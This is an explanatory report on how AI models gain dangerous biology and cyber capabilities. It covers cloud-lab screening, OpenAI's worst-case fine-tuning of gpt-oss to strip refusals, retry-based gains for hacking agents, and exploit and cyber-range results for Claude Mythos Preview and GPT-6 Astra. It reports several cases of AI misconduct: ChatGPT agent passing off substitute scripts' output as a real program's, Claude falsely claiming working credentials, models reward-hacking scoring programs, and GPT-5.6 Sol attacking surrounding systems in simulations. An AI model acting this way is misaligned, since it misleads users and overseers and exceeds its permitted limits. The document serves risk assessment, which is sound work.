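- Customer checks: the laboratory confirms who a customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a RAND report from 2024 that proposed such checks for cloud laboratories, similar to the "know your customer" rules in banking.
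- Screening of orders and protocols: software or staff compare the requested materials and steps with known hazards. ChemCrow's check against lists of chemical weapons is a simple version.
- Human review: a person approves the experiment before it runs. In one of the *La Agente Óptima* set-ups, a technician must confirm that the right vials are in place before any chemistry starts.

The checks in these experiments were mostly for quality and accident prevention. Ginkgo's program tested whether a design was valid and whether the robots could run it, and the technician confirmed that the vials matched the plan. Neither step tested whether the plan was harmful. Ginkgo's fixed list of ingredients limited misuse as a side effect, since GPT-5 could combine only what the staff had approved and stocked. A laboratory open to many kinds of work would have much less of that protection.

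Safeguards against deliberate misuse are not yet standard. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe screening between digital design and physical work as "largely voluntary", without estimating how many laboratories do it. They also say current biosecurity policy does not address the danger that remote laboratories could let non-experts run sophisticated experiments. Their roadmap includes screening as a new goal for its first year. For the second year, it includes a way to identify agents that work across institutions and hold them accountable. OpenAI says it assesses the biosecurity implications of the Ginkgo results under its safety framework, but that framework covers the company's models and not the laboratories that people connect to them.

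The number of cloud laboratories is growing. The US National Science Foundation has a programme to build a network of programmable cloud laboratories, and companies are investing heavily. Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues.

### Easier to monitor or easier to misuse

Some researchers, including Boiko and colleagues, regard central, automated laboratories as the safer option. A cloud laboratory can record every instruction, and Ginkgo's system also logged ingredient batch numbers, liquid-handling errors and instrument settings. A person working alone at a bench leaves no comparable record. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want signed records that nobody can alter and a clear identity for each agent.

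Cloud laboratories may also increase risk, because they do skilled physical work for people who could not do it themselves. The RAND report points out that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, which makes it unclear whose rules apply. Records help only if someone who can recognise a hazard examines them, and the operator may not know what a customer's sample contains.

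A simple calculation shows how much depends on screening. Let w be the chance that an attacker could do the physical work unaided, r the chance that a cloud laboratory could do it, and a the chance that the laboratory accepts the job. If a refusal costs the attacker nothing, their overall chance of getting the work done is

P = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Suppose w is 6%, about the share of Hong and colleagues' participants who completed the core sequence, and r is 50%, an invented figure. A laboratory that accepts every job then raises the attacker's chance of success, P, from 6% to 50%. One that accepts 10% of harmful jobs raises P to about 10%, and one that accepts 1% barely changes it. But if the attacker can try five laboratories that each independently accept 10% of harmful jobs, the chance that at least one accepts the job is 41%, and P rises to 24%.

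Good screening at one company is of limited use if a refused attacker can go to another that does not screen or has not been told about the refusal. The RAND report proposed that cloud laboratories form a security consortium to address this, modelled on the self-regulation of commercial DNA manufacturers. Reporting suspicious requests to the authorities would also help, because being refused would then carry a risk for the attacker.

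At present, cloud laboratories' dependence on people provides some unintended protection against misuse. At Ginkgo, staff had to obtain new ingredients and write new protocols, which gave them a chance to question an unusual request. Developers of self-driving laboratories are working to automate these tasks. If they succeed before screening becomes routine, laboratories will become more useful to both legitimate customers and attackers, and fewer people will be in a position to tell them apart.

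## OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

A company that runs a closed model can suspend a user's account, but it can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own machines. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports their methods and results.

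### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Those refusal rates are a poor guide to what someone could do with the model after modifying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

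A developer also can't recall an open-weight model, so any test that might change the decision to release it has to come before the release. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

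OpenAI makes such decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets a threshold called High for each of three fields. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers left another of the fields, AI self-improvement, out of their study because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to close the gap.

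### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, good RL software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective RL methods, which few outsiders could match.

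The adversary's budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) priced its own experiments at about $4.50 per H100 hour, and at that rate the run would cost about $9 million. Even $1 million, the low end of a seven-figure budget, would buy about a tenth of the original computing. This adversary mainly lacks data, experience and money for failed runs.

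Few people have such resources, but the cost of fine-tuning limits only who can make the first dangerous copy, not who can use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources like a developer's. It points out that a capable team can modify a model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

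### Two kinds of training

One kind of training made the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests. The researchers continued RL on the model but now rewarded it for complying instead of refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability, as measured by a benchmark of difficult science questions.

The other kind aimed to raise the model's ability in a single field. For biology, the model practised on specialist material with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking exercises in a computer terminal. The researchers scored a version without refusals separately from the versions with field-specific training, so they could tell how much of any gain came from removing refusals. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

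### Biology scores rose

The main biology tests measured knowledge and troubleshooting in text. The table gives the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on things that specialists learn in practice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
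| ProtocolQA | finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | below the expert |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After training, it scored higher than the experts. A rise like that reflects willingness to answer more than new knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help further.

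The model was still weak at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had added training aimed at this skill. For TroubleshootingBench, experts with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that could not be found online, then introduced mistakes. Someone working alone in a laboratory needs to be able to find such errors when an experiment fails. Even a high score would not have shown that the model could help someone do the physical work, because it only answered questions in writing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices who had AI models still mostly failed at the physical work.

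The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included tasks for agents, rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

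OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology during pre-training by filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut had worked, the researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering, but they also cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological hazards, and they suspect that the details of the method matter.

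### Cybersecurity scores hardly moved

In cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to find and exploit a deliberate weakness to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. The researchers held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps to reach a goal.

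Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI says that no model solved any range even then. These models date from mid-2025, and the scores don't show what later ones can do.

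The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks. The model didn't try to use the browser on 74% of tasks, and it found something useful by browsing on only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues then looked at why the model failed, and most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long a command could run, or wasted time on slow ones. It made mistakes using its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early, sometimes guessing the answer instead. METR's agents had failed at phishing in 2023 for similar reasons. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent tasks before release, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises added little.

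This explanation is plausible, and the comparison with o3 gives it some support. o3, a closed model with stronger general skills, matched or beat gpt-oss on these tests even after gpt-oss had trained for them. But the researchers didn't count how many failures of each type occurred, and a small or incomplete training set could have produced the same result. They acknowledge that the training set covered cryptography well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

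The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful solutions from a stronger one, and having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. Neither gained more than four points. That left simple repetition. To estimate how many tries it would take, they fitted this curve to pass@k, the share solved within k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. Suppose p is 5%. If attempts are fully independent, α is 1 and the model needs 27 attempts to reach 75%. If it tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it needs about 730. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts. An attacker with a private copy of a program could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its defenders.

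### A 40% gain for less than $36

Wei and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built a hacking agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, and allowed an imagined adversary eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36. The adversary had no help from experts or stronger models and received only feedback on whether a flag was right or wrong. The agent's success rate on the InterCode CTF benchmark rose from 58% to at least 81%.

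The researchers gave the adversary five ways to improve the agent.

- Retrying: the agent attempts the same task again from the beginning.
- More steps: the agent can take more actions before an attempt ends.
- Rewritten instructions: after a failure, the model writes advice for its next attempt.
- Self-training: the researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts.
- A new workflow: the model redesigns its own scaffolding.

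Almost all of the gain came from retrying. The agent failed about 15 of the 36 test tasks on a single attempt. About 7.0 remained unsolved after ten attempts with unchanged instructions, and 6.7 after ten with rewritten instructions.

Self-training is the closest match to OpenAI's experiment, and its effect was small. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 33 successful attempts improved the test score, but their own count of single-attempt failures rose from 16.2 to 16.8. A new workflow cut failures to 13.2.

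| | OpenAI's cyber test | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | gpt-oss-120b, with extensive agent training | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder |
| Tasks | professional challenges and cyber ranges | challenges from a contest for high-school students |
| Computing | seven-figure budget assumed | 8 chip-hours, under $36 |
| Attempts counted in the starting score | 12 | 1 |
| Result | no clear gain | 58% to at least 81% |

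Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams scored the model. OpenAI counted a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, both before and after fine-tuning. Its starting score therefore already included most of what Wei and colleagues measured as improvement.

The weaker starting model probably explains some of the rest. Qwen often wrote commands in a format that its scaffolding could not read, or repeated the same command until it ran out of steps. A better workflow removed nearly all the formatting errors. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use tools, so the model presumably had fewer such faults left to fix. METR's attempt to improve GPT-4 in 2024 likewise added little to OpenAI's own post-training.

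But a weak starting model does not guarantee large gains. The same Qwen agent failed about 37 of 40 tasks on Cybench, a harder benchmark, and about 194 of 200 from a university competition. Giving it 30 steps instead of 10 barely changed either figure. The cheap methods worked best on high-school tasks, which the agent already solved more than half the time. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school challenges because they were too easy to indicate much about risk. Running Wei and colleagues' methods on gpt-oss, with the same tasks and number of attempts, would show how much the starting model matters.

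Wei and colleagues still argue convincingly against testing an agent once and reporting the score. An attacker can usually tell whether a hack has succeeded, so they can try repeatedly and keep only what works. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving. They also recommend separate assessments for attacks that allow a fresh start, such as studying a copied program, and for those that don't, such as logging in to a system that locks the account after several failures. Retrying helps much less with the second kind, where improvements have to come before the attack.

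### The limits of OpenAI's test

Wallace and colleagues say that they may not have reached the model's full potential. Their training data was fairly small and left out many skills. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had achieved better results with agents that keep track of their progress and delegate tasks. Further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have added knowledge that RL could not. This is the best result that one capable team got with one set of methods, so someone else could do better.

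METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method as outside experts before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it says it acted on 11. The recommendations led to more training on finding errors in protocols and to the new TroubleshootingBench test. METR (2025) published its own account of the review, but a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve that account.

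METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. This matters because much of the reassurance depends on the comparison with o3, which was itself close to High in biology. It had beaten the expert scores on three of the four tests in use at the time, and fell short only on ProtocolQA. Performing worse than o3 therefore put a model below the High threshold, but not necessarily far below it.

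The review also excluded adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. This could give everyone else a more dangerous model, even if the company meant no harm.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company then released gpt-oss.

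### Fine-tuning tests in 2026

By 2026, researchers widely recommended tests of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. If fine-tuning produces little dangerous capability, the model may be hard to make dangerous, or the testers may not have found the best method.

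Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, post-training methods or tools change significantly, because earlier results may not apply to the new version.

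Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Selected security partners examined the model first, more users then got access through an online service, and the developer released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Early testers could report problems while the developer still controlled the model. Tse and colleagues do not say whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for harm, so the example illustrates a staged release but does not provide a second result to compare with OpenAI's.

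### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much danger beyond that of models people could already download. This added danger is the marginal risk of the release. The model's absolute risk is the danger it poses regardless of what else is available.

The marginal risk looked small. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models in biology, but usually not by much. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss without fine-tuning or a browser. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other models for harm, so the real difference was probably even smaller.

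OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Two more open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and OpenAI says they were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier.

There are good reasons to judge a release by its marginal risk. If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 would still have been on thousands of computers. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds very little danger if it only reproduces abilities that are widely available at low cost, and the benefits of an open release, such as independent research and private use, may then outweigh that danger.

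But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of a dangerous skill, and 60% would be unacceptable. If every new model scores four points higher than the last, the fifth one reaches 60%. Each developer could truthfully report that its model was only slightly better than what was already available.

Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the cumulative trend to check whether the threshold for release needs to change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that without such tracking, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

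An absolute limit has its own difficulties. Someone has to decide where to set it, and Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw access later. They also think the right level depends on how well society can defend itself, for example by screening DNA orders, so the limit could rise as defences improve. Nor does a limit restrain developers who don't observe it. Once one of them crosses it, other developers can again argue that their own releases add little.

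The margin in 2025 was narrow. In July, a month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held, open-weight models would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level in the first half of 2026 or soon after, even if no single release had looked like a large step.

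## Specialised dangers that came from general training

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss specifically in cybersecurity, but its skills there barely improved. Other models have become more dangerous in one field without any such training. OpenAI built ChatGPT agent for online research and office work, but it came close enough to a danger threshold in biology that OpenAI treated it as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, but the model became so good at it that the company at first gave it only to selected partners.

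### ChatGPT agent and biology

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent belonged to the same family as o3 and combined two earlier products, one that wrote research reports from many web pages and one that operated websites through a browser. It could also run code and open a user's files. None of these tools is specific to biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI nevertheless treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level.

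OpenAI called this a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help novices enough to meet the definition of High. But its earlier models were already on the edge of the threshold, and it reasoned that several improvements could together move a model past it, even if each looked minor.

The main tests used a version of the agent without refusals.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
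|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | above 20% in every category, as was o3 with a browser |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | no better than earlier models, but above the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit Knowledge | above a strong expert's 63%, below the experts' combined 80% |
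| 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed | failed them too |
| 10 questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Most of these results give little reason to put the agent in a higher class than o3. The exception is the last row, from SecureBio. Its testers found that the agent beat o3 on tasks that depended on combining several sources and matched it on other tasks. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone with harmful intentions. But ten questions are a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 typically got wrong. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about once in 20 tries.

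The agent was also unreliable when using specialist software. When it failed to install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's own.

Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because those people already have laboratory experience and can judge what they read. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills. Some of the agent's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

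The missing evidence could have come only from novices doing laboratory work, and none of these tests included that. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, since published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gives a result for the planning stage. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the other group would have. Hong and colleagues' trial, in which novices did the laboratory work, found no clear benefit. The case for treating the agent as High is therefore stronger for planning than for laboratory work.

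In cybersecurity, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. A browser had also helped gpt-oss mainly in biology. Facts about biology are scattered across many publications, so a better research tool removes a real limit there, but it helps much less when a model gets stuck halfway through a cyberattack.

### Claude Code in an espionage campaign

By the autumn of 2025, coding agents had become good enough for attackers to use them in real operations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers built their own scaffolding around the model rather than retraining it, and relied mostly on ordinary security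 software.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It sometimes said it had login details, but they didn't work, or it presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic saw these false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

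Security researchers doubted parts of the account. Some complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies check the account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted by Ars Technica, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does.

The figure of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. An agent that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the actions in any operation, even if a few human decisions determine whether the operation succeeds. The low number of successful break-ins suggests that the agent saved the attackers labour more than it gave them new abilities. Still, they got that help from a commercial product designed for writing software.

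### What Anthropic says it trained

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a weakness, called a vulnerability, and then write code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could do both.

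In one comparison, Anthropic gave the models vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. In another comparison, the models looked for faults in about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, and Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program's flow, on ten targets.

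Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they say also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because repairing a fault and exploiting it both require understanding how the program fails. An agent that can run a program, test a guess and try again can do so for either purpose. The researchers used a simple scaffold, with Anthropic's ordinary coding agent and a short instruction, so elaborate hacking software does not explain the result.

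When Anthropic published these claims, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed, so the company withheld the details and outsiders could check very little. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

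Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. The general improvements that Anthropic describes seem to have helped most with exploits, where the older model had been weakest.

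### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI uses a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure whether models can combine such skills. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

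In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. However, the newer version also finished three of ten runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Epoch AI also found the newer version much stronger than the earlier one on Epoch's wider set of benchmarks.

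Small gains in reliability compound over 32 steps, as they did in METR's long tasks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the share of runs it finishes, from 30% to 60%. Ordinary progress in avoiding errors can therefore look like a sudden jump in hacking ability.

AISI's ranges are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. The Last Ones had no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. However, the test may have understated the model's ability, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving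 at that limit.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

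In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI placed at this level. When the company's experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown vulnerabilities in both and turned them into working exploits. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because it might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

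This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, because testers can run an exploit to see whether it works but can't safely check whether a novice could make a biological weapon. However, the evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, which is weak support for the word "many" in OpenAI's definition.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the security company Irregular was more cautious about protected targets. It judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 52% for evasion was almost the same as the older model's 51%. Attackers need to avoid detection in a defended network, so a test without defenders can make such a model look more dangerous than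 it is.

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It also trained the model to refuse more often. Astra was more capable of carrying out an attack than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests written to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder range with these safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the range as a network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

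| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists the test's weaknesses. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. AISI had switched off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and used no cloud services.

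Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. The result on this network shows that a model can now succeed without planted weaknesses. The test did not measure how much an active defence would change the result.

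### How general was the training?

Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview may make the gain sound broader than it was. Modern "general" training includes a lot of programming, and programming material includes vulnerability reports, fixes and discussions of how attacks work. A company can train a model on all of this without intending to teach it to hack. Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train these abilities describes its aim, not how much security material the model learned from.

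Some of the evidence fits this objection. Mythos Preview and Astra improved most at writing exploits, which is close to ordinary programming, and Astra barely improved at evasion. In the transfer experiments described earlier, RL carried a skill into a new setting only if pre-training had included some examples from that setting. A model that had never seen security material would probably have gained much less.

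In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Using METR's results, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. A general skill used in both kinds of task could produce such similar rates, but so could training that concentrates on code.

*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by a commentator writing as uberdavid, suggests a more specific cause. During RL on programming tasks, models sometimes find flaws in the scoring program and get rewarded for exploiting them. On this view, Anthropic accidentally taught Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in systems. This is conjecture, and OpenAI's tests give some reason to doubt it, because they show that a model can be better at hacking but less inclined to cheat. In simulations where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving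 its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of cases. Astra never did, although it was the better hacker. But OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its limits, so the model could have learned the skill through cheating and lost the habit later.

Training gpt-oss on security exercises had only a weak effect, which is evidence against such training being the main cause. Much more of it might have worked better, but the experiment suggests that a model first needs the general skills that Anthropic credits.

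Pre-training and later training were probably both necessary. Pre-training supplied knowledge of software and its weaknesses, and later training made the models reliable enough to use it over many steps. The gain was general in that it came from training for ordinary work, but it was strongest in the hazardous field most similar to that work. A developer could test this explanation by training two otherwise identical models, one without material about security, and comparing their ability to write exploits. If the model trained without that material did nearly as well, filtering it out would offer little protection. Removing the underlying skill would then take away much of what makes a coding agent useful, including its ability to find and repair faults.

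## How general and narrow gains differ for risk assessment

General and narrow gains can make a model equally good at the same harmful task, but they spread differently and leave an attacker with different obstacles. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What changed | Breadth of the gain | Cost | Who could do it | Bottleneck affected | Real-world result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's phishing agent (2023) | scaffolding and a browser for GPT-4 | general | low, no retraining | a programmer with access to the model | keeping a long task on course | failed, and no email reached the target |
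| Automated phishing trial (2024) | web search and instructions for two commercial models | general ability put to one use | about $16,000 of work | a small team | labour of researching each target | 54% of volunteers clicked, the same as for experts' emails |
| Coscientist (2023) | web search, manuals and a robot for GPT-4 | narrow | no retraining, but a robot | a chemistry laboratory | running experiments | two harmless reactions, with the chemicals supplied |
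| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | a link to a cloud laboratory | narrow | six months of laboratory work | a company with an automated laboratory | choosing among thousands of mixtures | one harmless protein at 40% less per gram |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss (2025) | no more refusals, plus training in biology and hacking | narrow | seven-figure budget assumed | a skilled RL team, then anyone with a copy | willingness to answer | none, only tests on computers |
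| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | better general training | general, but strongest in exploits | undisclosed | a few leading companies | turning a vulnerability into an exploit | unknown flaws found in real software |

The cost of a gain does not show whether it is general or narrow. A small team could build the phishing system for about $16,000, while OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget for narrow training in hacking and found almost no improvement.

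General gains change many risks at once. An agent that becomes better at recovering from its errors also becomes better at phishing, breaking into networks and planning laboratory work, and everyone who uses the model gets the improvement. Someone who assesses only one of those harms will miss most of the effect.

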